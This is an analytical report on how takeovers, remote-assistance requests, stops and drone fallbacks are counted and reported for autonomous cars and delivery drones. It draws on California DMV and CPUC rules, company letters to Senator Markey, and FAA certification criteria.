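| | Tests with a safety driver | Driverless tests | Deployed cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that led to a takeover | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
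| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that need no such person |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

The measure in the first row is the closest replacement for disengagements. Its full name is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. A company reports one only when the safety driver took over in response. This leaves out the routine and precautionary takeovers that the DMV objected to in the old reports. Manufacturers had made the same objection and opposed any expansion of those reports. The companies being measured had a large say in choosing the new measure, though this does not make their objection wrong.

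The new definition excludes many nuisance triggers, but it may also exclude some real demands. Suppose a car with working sensors and no software fault misjudges a cyclist's speed and starts to turn across the cyclist's path, so the safety driver takes over. Under the old rule, this was a disengagement because safety required it, but now it counts only if the misjudgement is a malfunction or degradation.

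The rules don't make clear whether a single bad decision by the system counts. The definition refers to a system that cannot do its part of the driving "on a sustained basis", which suggests that one bad decision is not enough. But the list of causes companies can choose from includes other road users' actions, the weather and road conditions, which suggests a broader reading. Companies could therefore still classify the same event differently, as they did before.

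Hard braking has a numerical threshold, which leaves much less room for judgement. A test car must report a braking event if all of these are true:

- it slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour;
- it decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second;
- the speed limit on the road is 35 miles per hour or higher.

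Braking at 5 metres per second squared for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 metres per second, so a reportable event must involve slightly harder or longer braking than that minimum. For example, braking at 6 metres per second squared for half a second would just reach the threshold.

Sudden braking can cause other drivers to hit the car from behind. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The federal road safety regulator investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

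The DMV raised the threshold during drafting because braking can be the right response to danger, and counting many sensible stops would mislead the public. It limited reporting to faster roads, where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision, but this excludes many city streets, where much of the testing takes place. Companies must name the type of object their system detected, but the DMV dropped a requirement to explain what led to each event because manual review would take too much work. The reports will show that a car braked for what its system identified as a pedestrian, but not whether a pedestrian was there. The braking rate will therefore mix correct triggers with nuisance triggers, as the disengagement rate did.

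Immobilizations apply only to driverless cars, and rates are calculated per mile travelled. The new system is clearly better than the old one in one respect, because companies now have to report miles and some failures for deployed cars.

The DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare, so monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV's instructions explain how companies submit the data but set no date for publishing it. A full year of monthly data will not exist before the second half of 2027, and it can't be joined to the old series because the events are different. The old reports stop at the end of November 2025, leaving a gap of most of a year in the public record of takeovers.

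Regulators can act before they have a rate. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

### Takeovers in customers' cars

Many more people act as safety drivers in their own cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the best-known supervised system. The car steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. Engineers class such systems as Level 2 on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. California's disengagement reports covered only Level 3 and above, where the system drives without constant supervision.

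Tesla therefore stayed out of the series almost entirely. It reported no autonomous miles for 2018 and said it was collecting data from customers' cars instead. By the time the 2021 figures came out, the DMV had said it was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate a test version of Full Self-Driving, which untrained customers were using on public roads. But the final reports excluded Level 2 systems, and the 2026 measures for deployed cars apply only to Level 3 and above. California does not require companies to report takeover rates for the supervised cars that people can buy.

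Besides the state's reports, takeover rates for these cars can come from owners who log their own trips or from testers who drive a set route. Neither kind of rate is directly comparable with a DMV figure. Owners' logs are particularly subject to selection bias, because owners decide when to switch the system on and may avoid using it where it drives badly.

Suppose an owner drives 900 highway miles with the system on and takes over three times. The owner then drives 100 city miles by hand, because the system would need a takeover every 10 miles there. The logged rate is 300 miles per takeover. If the owner had used the system for the whole trip, there would have been 13 takeovers, or one about every 77 miles. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because an enthusiast testing the system's limits may choose difficult routes.

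The people who join such a project may also differ from other owners, for example by being more attentive, more forgiving or quicker to install new software. If a few of them contribute most of the miles, the effective sample size is closer to the number of drivers than to the number of trips. Two hundred takeovers logged by ten people are fairly weak evidence of how often a thousand other owners would take over.

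A road test with hired drivers and a fixed route avoids some of these problems but usually covers a short distance. If testers took over 20 times in 1,000 miles, the average would be 50 miles per takeover, with a 95% interval from about 32 to 82 miles. That interval reflects chance but not the choice of route, which could matter more.

Definitions are at least as loose as in California's old reports. An owner who presses the accelerator to speed up a hesitant car has intervened without switching the system off, and logs may differ in whether they include this. Owners also take over for convenience, such as to choose a different parking space.

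Untrained owners also monitor the car less reliably than professional safety drivers do. Drivers who have stopped paying attention take over less often, so miles per takeover could rise because the software improved or because drivers trust it too much. Telling these apart requires crash data from the same cars over the same miles.

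## Remote help and stops in driverless cars

A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so its main fallbacks are to request advice from a person elsewhere or to stop. Companies log these events in detail but publish very little about how often they happen. In 2026, seven of them declined to tell a US senator how often their cars request remote advice. California collects counts of long stops, which can be used to calculate a partial rate for Waymo.

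### From request to answer

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance to a dispatcher supporting a human truck driver. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and its letter was one of seven that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026 in reply to questions about their remote staff.

According to Waymo's letter, a request goes through these steps:

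1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed confidently, because Waymo treats the extra check as a safety redundancy.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent whose certification covers that type of question. Agents don't watch particular cars between requests.
3. The agent looks at the situation and answers. Some requests only need a check of whether the cabin is clean or empty, while others need a suggested path around an obstacle.
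4. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and often resolves the question before the answer arrives.
5. If advice does arrive, the car compares it with current conditions and then uses, delays or rejects it.

Waymo says the average time from a request for help to an answer is "a matter of seconds" but gives no exact figure. In a video it published in 2024, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

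Other companies describe a similar process. When a Motional robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area, it stops, asks a remote agent for help and proposes a plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blockage. Motional says the car will not follow either plan if it detects an object in the way.

The car's own software requests remote help when its uncertainty passes a threshold that engineers choose. A company could therefore lower its request rate by raising that threshold, even if its cars drove no better.

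### When no answer comes

A vehicle may get no answer from remote staff because the connection fails or every agent is busy. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing answer should not affect the truck's safety, and the truck would respond with a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars move to a safe position and stop. If remote staff can't resolve the problem, the car stays there and the company may send someone. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over.

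*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, objects that these plans depend on the car being able to reach a safe place without advice. The objection is fair, because an obstacle that makes a car request help may also block its way to the kerb.

A slow answer can cause a different problem from a lost connection. Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that when one of its cars requests confirmation at a dark traffic signal, it waits for an agent to reply. The wait is usually short. A long one may leave the car stopped at an intersection, which is cautious about cross traffic but can block everyone behind it.

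### Tesla's low-speed remote control

Waymo, Aurora, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox all say that their remote staff cannot drive the cars. According to Tesla's letter, remote operators for its robotaxi service in Austin can take direct control as a last resort. Before that, they can give advice, change the route, restart systems, or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

Tesla lets a remote operator take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the operator can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this happens rarely and lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff.

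Waymo's remote agents can also do slightly more than advise a car. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Connection delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not give Markey a figure for its delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to agents abroad. Its agents' advice does not control the steering or brakes.

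A fair count would separate remote takeovers, in which a person replaces the driving software, from other remote interventions, such as confirming that a road is closed. If Tesla reported ten interventions and Waymo reported a thousand, the totals alone would not show which service relied more on people.

### Seven companies and no rates

Markey sent 14 questions to each company on 3 February 2026. One asked how often remote sessions happen, per mile or per trip, and what share of them change the car's driving plan. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that every company refused to disclose the frequency, even though the office followed up with further questions. The published letters bear this out:

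| Company | Response on frequency |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, is not comparable between companies and is confidential |
| Motional | No rate, but a change in the types of request |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets for omitted answers |
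| Waymo | The raw count is "not material" and the data are trade secrets |
| Zoox | No rate and no specific reason |

Motional's partial answer doesn't show whether its total number of remote interactions rose or fell. In 2022, about 90% of them helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. If there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, for example, about 900 involved such obstacles. If the other 100 stayed the same, obstacle cases fell to about six and the total fell by almost 90%. But if obstacle cases stayed at 900, the total rose to 15,000. Motional says its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, which makes a fall in the total more plausible.

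Waymo gave the most detailed reasons. It says that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how well they drive. This is a reasonable objection to publishing only the raw count. If, out of 100 requests, the cars resolved 90 themselves, agents confirmed the car's plan in eight and agents gave a new plan in two, a person would have changed a car's course only twice.

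Waymo could solve this problem by publishing all three numbers. Markey asked for the share of sessions that changed the driving plan, which is close to the measure that matters in Waymo's argument. If that share is very small, publishing it would support Waymo's case.

The raw count of requests also matters for staffing. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough agents. A car that could probably have proceeded alone may still wait in the same queue as one that needs help.

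Waymo adds that better software has materially reduced requests per mile. Nobody outside the company can check this without the figures. Even with the figures, the fall could be due to a higher threshold for sending requests rather than better software, so Waymo would also need to report changes to the threshold.

The history of California's disengagement reports supports May Mobility's objection that the numbers are not comparable. Companies define a session differently and drive on different roads, which is a good reason not to rank them by request rate. A single company's trend could still be informative if its definition stayed the same.

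The claim of trade secrecy is harder for outsiders to judge. A breakdown by city and hour could show competitors where a company struggles or plans to expand. One national rate per year would reveal much less, and none of the letters explains why publishing an aggregate figure would cause serious harm.

Another argument against publishing the number of requests is that it could discourage them, though the companies did not say this directly. A manager who wants a better public figure might raise the threshold for requesting help so that cars proceed alone more often. The same incentive affected safety drivers under the disengagement rules. Publishing crashes and traffic violations alongside requests would make such a change easier to notice, though probably only after some harm.

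The companies have withheld the number of requests for remote help and their outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether most requests lapse or only confirm what the car already planned. If they do, Markey's office goes too far in treating frequent requests as a sign that cars are less autonomous than companies suggest.

### What staffing can and cannot show

Because no rate has been published, some commentators use staff numbers instead. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives more than four million miles a week. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* presents this staffing level as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input.

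The figures show that people are not driving the fleet remotely. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. Assuming the cars average 15 miles per hour, four million miles a week take about 267,000 hours of driving. Even if every agent were always attending to one car, they could cover only about 4% of that driving.

But short requests could still be very frequent. Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time. The calculation is then:

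11,760 hours × 0.5 × 120 answers per hour = 705,600 answers per week

Dividing four million miles by 705,600 gives one answer every 5.7 miles. The result depends heavily on the two assumptions, neither of which comes from Waymo:

| Time per answer | Share of time busy | Miles per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 80% | 1.2 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 5.7 |
| 3 minutes | 30% | 57 |

Requests could be more frequent than answers, because many lapse before an agent answers. If four out of five lapsed without taking any of an agent's time, one answer every 5.7 miles would mean one request about every 1.1 miles. On the other hand, the 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, which also deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary questions.

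The staffing figures are therefore compatible with both very frequent and fairly rare requests, so they can't be used to estimate the true rate. Having 70 agents for 3,000 cars doesn't prove that requests are rare.

In a rare public disclosure, Cruise told CNBC in November 2023, shortly after halting its driverless service, that its cars had started a remote session about every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive at the time, wrote that staff were assisting the cars 2% to 4% of the time. Assuming an average speed of 10 miles per hour in dense city driving, a car would take 27 minutes to travel 4.5 miles. If staff assisted it for 2% to 4% of that time, the average session would last about 30 to 65 seconds.

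Cruise's figure shows that a driverless service could operate with a request for remote help every few miles. It can't be used to estimate Waymo's rate in 2026, because the software, the roads and the threshold for sending a request all differ. Cruise disclosed the figure while under intense scrutiny over a crash and did not go on to report it regularly.

Staffing ratios in China are an even less useful measure of how often driverless cars need help, because regulators set them out of caution and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. Waymo's figures work out at about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

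### A partial rate from California

California's reports on stopped cars are a more direct measure. In its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the CPUC, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, chose to collect data on each stoppage. The decision followed complaints that driverless cars had blocked traffic, interfered with public transport and impeded first responders. Until then, companies did not have to submit details of stops without a collision.

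A stoppage event is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Companies must report these events if they hold a deployment permit or if they make more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter under the pilot programme. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* shows that Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its deployment reports since 2022, and the agency lists those claims as still under review.

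Even so, some totals are public. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses the CPUC data to report 161,824 "remote assistance stops" in California from July to September 2026. These are probably the stoppage events described above under a different name. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, so there were 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 206 miles.

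With a count this large, the definition of what is counted matters much more than chance. A Poisson interval would extend only about half a percent on either side of the count, and even strong clustering would leave it fairly narrow. But the count leaves out every request that an agent or the car resolved within two minutes, which may be nearly all of them. It can also include stops in which the car didn't need the help it received.

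Hubbard found the same rate of stops per mile in the second and third quarters, but the rate per ride rose. Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter while driving 18% more miles, mostly without passengers. Stops rose from about 3.3 to 4.0 per 100 rides, based on second-quarter rides and miles compiled by Platform Aeronaut, a third-party tracker. When stops per ride rise, a passenger service affects other road users more for each ride it sells, even if the cars drive just as well.

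Long stops per mile stayed flat between those two quarters, but this is only a limited check on Waymo's statement that requests per mile have fallen. Two quarters are too short to test a claim about several years, and requests could fall while long stops stayed the same if the software improved only at handling easy questions.

The stop rate and the staffing calculation together give a very wide range for how often agents answer requests. If the California figure were typical of the whole fleet, agents would deal with at least one long stop about every 206 miles. Under the middle assumptions in the staffing table, they could answer 36 times as many requests. The actual rate could be anywhere in between, or outside that range if the assumptions are wrong.

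Stop counts also leave out cars that should have stopped but didn't, such as those that drive into construction zones. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through such zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and request confirmation only in some cases. Waymo's account to the CPUC gives this sequence:

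| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | Cars detect the first dark signals and have no notable trouble crossing |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park cars or recall them |
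| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

Each car's fallback worked as intended, since waiting for confirmation is cautious. But hundreds of cars had the same problem at once and relied on the same remote agents.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld the number of stops at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed a total of 1,593 long stops, but still claimed that such data in other reports are confidential. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars.

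From July to September 2026, Waymo's California fleet averaged about 1,760 long stops a day, which is more than the outage total if Hubbard's figure uses the same definition. The outage stops, however, took place within 11 hours in part of one city, rather than across the state over 24 hours.

The rate per mile must have been much higher than usual. If each of the 829 cars in the affected area drove 50 miles there, which is a guess, the rate was about 38 stops per 1,000 miles, roughly eight times the 2026 average.

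The episode also suggests that the staffing calculation may overstate how many requests agents can handle. If 70 agents took 30 seconds per answer and had half their time free, they could give 4,200 extra answers an hour. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if the cars had requested confirmation at every one, all within two hours, agents would have received about 3,500 requests an hour, yet answers slowed down. Cars may have sent repeated requests, or requests at signals they did not cross. Fewer agents may also have been on duty in December, answers may have taken longer than 30 seconds, or only some agents may have had the right certification.

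After the outage, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert relies on the raw count of requests, which weakens Waymo's argument that this count is not material. Waymo also created a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A company can therefore lower its request rate without changing how its cars drive through an intersection.

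### A wrong answer about a school bus

An agent's answer can be wrong, as it was before a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026.

Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence, whether a slow connection had made the information out of date, and why the car followed the advice. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, but the office does not show that this agent was one of them.

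The type of question probably matters more than the length of the delay. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the car requested a fact it had failed to determine itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road ahead may also have been clear, in which case a check for objects in the path would not have stopped the car.

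A company can therefore be right that its cars reject paths leading to a collision, even though they sometimes accept a wrong answer about a traffic law. A better safeguard for these requests might be requiring a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or having the car stay put whenever its own evidence conflicts with the answer. Either would make some cars wait longer behind ordinary buses.

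One case can't show how often agents are wrong, but it does show why the number of requests matters for safety. Suppose, for illustration, that agents gave one wrong answer in every 10,000. At 705,600 answers a week, about 70 would be wrong. If agents answered only once every 206 miles, about two a week would be wrong. Most wrong answers might be harmless, such as a mistake about a dirty seat, so it would be more useful to know the error rate for questions that affect how the car drives.

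### Immobilizations and city counts

California's DMV now collects a narrower count than the CPUC does, because it counts a stop as an immobilization only if the stop ends with someone retrieving the car or driving it away. The first quarterly reports were due in September 2026, but no total from them was widely known by early December.

The California State Assembly's background paper uses the Waymo cars that stopped during the power cut as an example of immobilization, but most of those stops would not count under the new definition because the car eventually drove itself away. This happened in more than 96% of the 1,593 stops. At most 63 remain, and some of those cars had parked out of the flow of traffic. The immobilization count alone would therefore leave out most of the congestion that evening.

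The definition also counts a stop as an immobilization if a remote driver steers the stuck car out of the lane, but not if an agent's advice lets the car drive itself out, however long it blocked traffic. A company using Tesla's method in California could therefore report more immobilizations than one using Waymo's, even if its cars cleared the lane sooner.

The reports should still be useful for studying serious stops. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* has fields for the location, the length of the stop and the attempts to move the car before someone intervened. It also has codes for stops that block emergency vehicles, occur on rail tracks or involve several vehicles. The code for several vehicles would help analysts find clusters and avoid counting one outage as dozens of independent failures.

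Some immobilizations don't reflect the quality of the driving software. In 2023, activists deliberately stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Including such stops would raise the count even if the cars were driving no worse than before.

Before these reports, cities relied mainly on complaints. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority described a series of 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic, in some cases apparently for hours. The Assembly's paper quotes the description but gives no total. The authority believed the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most of the reported incidents happened late at night, when few people were around to see them, and because many witnesses would not think to call 911.

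Call records are therefore poor evidence of how often cars stop. The number of calls depends on the time of day, the street and how patient people are, and it could rise because more people had learned to recognise a stuck robotaxi. The records are better evidence of harm to others, since callers usually notice a car because it is in the way. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand during the power cut. This is a tiny share of the 1,593 stops, but it may be more useful to an ambulance crew than the total.

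## Return, landing and parachute fallbacks in drones

A drone falls if its motors stop, so it can't respond to a problem by simply stopping, as a driverless car usually can. Rotor drones can hover only until their batteries run out, and fixed-wing drones have to keep moving to stay in the air. Drones therefore have several fallbacks, from a short wait in the air to a parachute. The big delivery companies don't regularly publish how often these fallbacks trigger.

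### The ladder of fallbacks

Designs differ, but a typical drone tries the milder options first:

| Fallback | Typical triggers | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position by hovering or circling | Brief loss of the radio link, another aircraft nearby | Little directly, but it drains the battery |
| Return to base | Longer loss of the link, low battery, a boundary ahead | Anything on the way home that the drone fails to detect |
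| Land somewhere closer | Battery too low to get home, position error, bad weather, a failed part | People and property at the landing spot |
| Cut power | A boundary breach that nothing else has stopped | The drone and whatever is underneath |
| Open a parachute | Loss of control or lift | Whatever the drone drifts onto |

Some faults rule out the milder fallbacks. A drone that can no longer determine its position can't navigate home, so it may have to land where it is.

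*Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in the Federal Register, requires Wing's 15-pound Hummingbird delivery drone to carry out a predetermined action automatically and immediately when it loses its radio link. The flight manual must describe that action and define the minimum link quality below which the pilot can no longer count on controlling the drone. A higher minimum would produce more lost-link triggers with the same radio.

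One pilot may oversee up to 20 Hummingbirds, so a single radio fault could make 20 drones return home at once. A log might record 20 triggers that all had the same cause.

The low-battery trigger has to allow for wind. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone cruises at up to 73 miles per hour and serves customers within about 7.5 miles, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Flying home from that distance at full speed takes about 6.2 minutes in still air but 8.5 minutes against a 20-mile-per-hour headwind. A monitor that ignored the wind could trigger a return that the battery can't complete.

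When Amazon's MK30 drone can't continue safely, it makes a "safe contingent landing". It switches from forward to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. Unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic and, in rare cases, multiple system failures can trigger this. Amazon tests the process by simulating failures and adding complications such as fog or a blocked landing area.

A parachute slows the fall but removes control over where the drone lands. If a drone opens one at 400 feet and sinks at 15 feet per second, the descent takes about 27 seconds, and a 20-mile-per-hour wind would carry the drone nearly 800 feet sideways. A parachute released near the ground may not have time to open.

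### Two drones that cut power in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025), the first had dropped its package at a dummy house and was about to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. The second did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes about 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 miles per hour.

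RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the accident record for one crash from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The record gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and lists no injuries. The altitude readings came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report, the faulty readings led the software to treat the drones as landed.

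Cutting power after touchdown is a routine, harmless step, not a fallback. But the error resembles a nuisance trigger, because a monitor wrongly detected touchdown and cut power in the air, destroying the drone.

Accounts differ on whether rain contributed. Bloomberg cited NTSB documents describing how the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB found no rain in the area that day in its final report, which deserves more weight. Either way, the false altitude and the software update remain the main explanation.

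Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a second way of detecting a landing. Futurism's *Droning On* reports that it had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which the ground pressed in when the drone touched down. The MK30 has no such switches. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident.

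When the lidar falsely detected a landing at 217 feet, the switches probably would not have, since nothing was pressing on them. They would have prevented the crash only if the software required both sensors to detect a landing before cutting power. Suppose the lidar falsely detected a landing once in 100,000 flights and the switches once in 1,000. If the faults were independent, both would be wrong once in 100 million flights. The drawback of requiring both is that a stuck switch could leave the propellers spinning after a real landing. That danger is fairly small for a drone that drops its packages from about 13 feet and normally lands only at its base.

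Amazon says the MK30's redundant systems prevent any single failure from causing a loss of control. Redundant hardware can protect against a broken part, but it may not help when every copy runs the same faulty software. Two of the drones failed in the same way within four minutes, which is consistent with a shared software fault. Amazon was testing a software upgrade at the time, so the crashes are weak evidence of how often drones running an established version would fail.

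Amazon paused its commercial service in January 2025 and resumed it in April. The company said it paused to address dust interfering with the altitude sensors, and that the crashes were not the primary reason.

In October 2025, two MK30 drones struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, minutes apart. These collisions look more like missed demands, because they suggest that the drones' obstacle detection failed to trigger an avoiding manoeuvre in time. Flight data show the second drone descending from about 200 feet to 60 feet before contact was lost. The NTSB's preliminary report does not establish whether the descent began before the collision, so even a detailed flight log may not show whether a fallback triggered.

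### What certification counts as a failure

The FAA can certify small drones through durability and reliability testing. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* presents this as a route for aircraft that existing airworthiness standards don't suit. The applicant flies the whole drone for many hours under the conditions it will meet in service, instead of analysing every part in detail.

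The Hummingbird has to complete these flights without any failure that leads to:

- loss of flight, meaning that it can't complete the flight as planned;
- loss of control;
- loss of containment, meaning that it leaves its permitted area;
- an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

The FAA counts a parachute descent as loss of flight, and therefore a test failure, if it leads to an unplanned landing outside the recovery zone, even if the parachute works perfectly and prevents a dangerous crash. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected that some drones monitor their own condition and land early to avoid losing control. It argued that such a landing should not count as a failure if the drone lands somewhere safer.

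The FAA accepted that these landings may improve safety but still counts them as failures unless the drone lands at a site agreed in the test plan. It explained that this test measures the drone's reliability, while a separate test covers the consequences of failures. In the separate test, engineers cause probable failures, such as losing a motor, the radio link or satellite positioning. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for another delivery drone, the Flirtey F4.5, requires a demonstration that a probable failure will not cause loss of containment or control.

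Separating the tests is sensible because a drone that often needs its parachute is unreliable even if the parachute always works. But the reliability result also depends on how many landing sites are agreed. With more sites, a drone could make the same number of early landings and have fewer of them counted as failures.

The required hours vary. The FAA originally based them on the population density below the drone, but its criteria for Amazon's older MK27-2 replaced that with limits for the operating environment (FAA, 2022). For the Hummingbird, the test requirements depend on the reliability level that Wing proposes, and the FAA settles them in a separate document called a means of compliance. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a study by an FAA-funded university group, recommended publishing the general version of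 that document.

The FAA also declined to set a maximum failure rate. The Air Line Pilots Association had suggested a standard such as one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through flight tests alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

If a failure occurs, the FAA decides whether the applicant needs more test hours and may reset the total to zero. A final clean run can therefore look better than the drone's full history. Suppose a drone fails once every 500 hours on average and must fly 1,000 hours without a failure to pass. It has about a 14% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 52% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if the redesigns between attempts fix nothing. Publishing the failed attempts would make the result much easier to interpret.

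Certification was also slow in its early years, which helps to explain why it produced little evidence about failure rates at the time. ASSURE's researchers followed several applicants for 23 months and reported in December 2022 that the process, originally expected to take 90 days, had taken far longer. After two and a half years, only a few companies had reached the critical flight tests.

### Millions of deliveries and no trigger rate

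Wing and Zipline, another delivery company, had together completed more than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, according to FLYING. That is enough to measure fairly rare triggers. If one delivery in 10,000 had ended in an unplanned landing, there would have been about 200 such landings. But neither company regularly publishes its number of returns, diversions or parachute openings, so outsiders can't calculate the real rate.

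It is unclear how many flights Amazon's drones have made. They passed 100 deliveries in 2023, and as of November 2025 the company had not updated that figure. So its known crashes can't be turned into a rate per delivery, and several happened during tests.

Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, so even a very low rate of unplanned landings could matter. If one flight in 100,000 ended in an unplanned landing, there would be 5,000 such landings a year, or about 14 a day. The harm would depend on where the drones came down, so reports would be more useful if they separated landings at prepared sites from those in streets and gardens.

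### What operators must report

Current US reporting rules focus on harm. Under Part 107, the FAA's standard rules for small drones, a pilot must report a flight within 10 days if it causes a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Delivery companies usually operate under other certificates and exemptions, which can add reporting conditions. The NTSB's definition of a drone accident covers deaths, serious injuries, and substantial damage to a drone that has an airworthiness certificate or approval.

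The European Union also limits mandatory reporting for lower-risk drones. If a drone needs no certificate or declaration under EU aviation law, Regulation 376/2014 applies only when someone is killed or seriously injured, or when the event involves an aircraft with people on board. For other drones, operators must report events that may pose a significant safety risk. The regulation also restricts public access to individual reports.

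The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would require much broader reporting for drone flights beyond the operator's visual range. Operators would report each drone's flight hours and several types of event. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists unplanned or precautionary landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area, and damage above $500. The FAA could then calculate rates from the event counts and flight hours.

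Some triggers might still go unreported, such as holding position or giving way to another aircraft, which the fact sheet does not list. A low-battery return to base might count as a precautionary landing or a normal one, depending on the final definition. The reports would go to the FAA, and the public would see rates only if the agency released them.

The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it had been under White House review since 10 July and had a legal deadline of 7 December.

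The rule could also change how often drones trigger their fallbacks. In a January 2026 notice reopening comments, the FAA described a plan to give these drones right of way over many crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Exceptions would apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A drone with right of way might make fewer avoiding manoeuvres even if it were no better at detecting aircraft. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed right of way.

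Another dispute is over whether Part 108 would remove the human fallback. Staff called flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of steering the drone. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that critics saw this as removing human intervention, but the FAA's fact sheet says coordinators would intervene when necessary. A coordinator could still order a landing, but might have no way to correct a bad one by hand.

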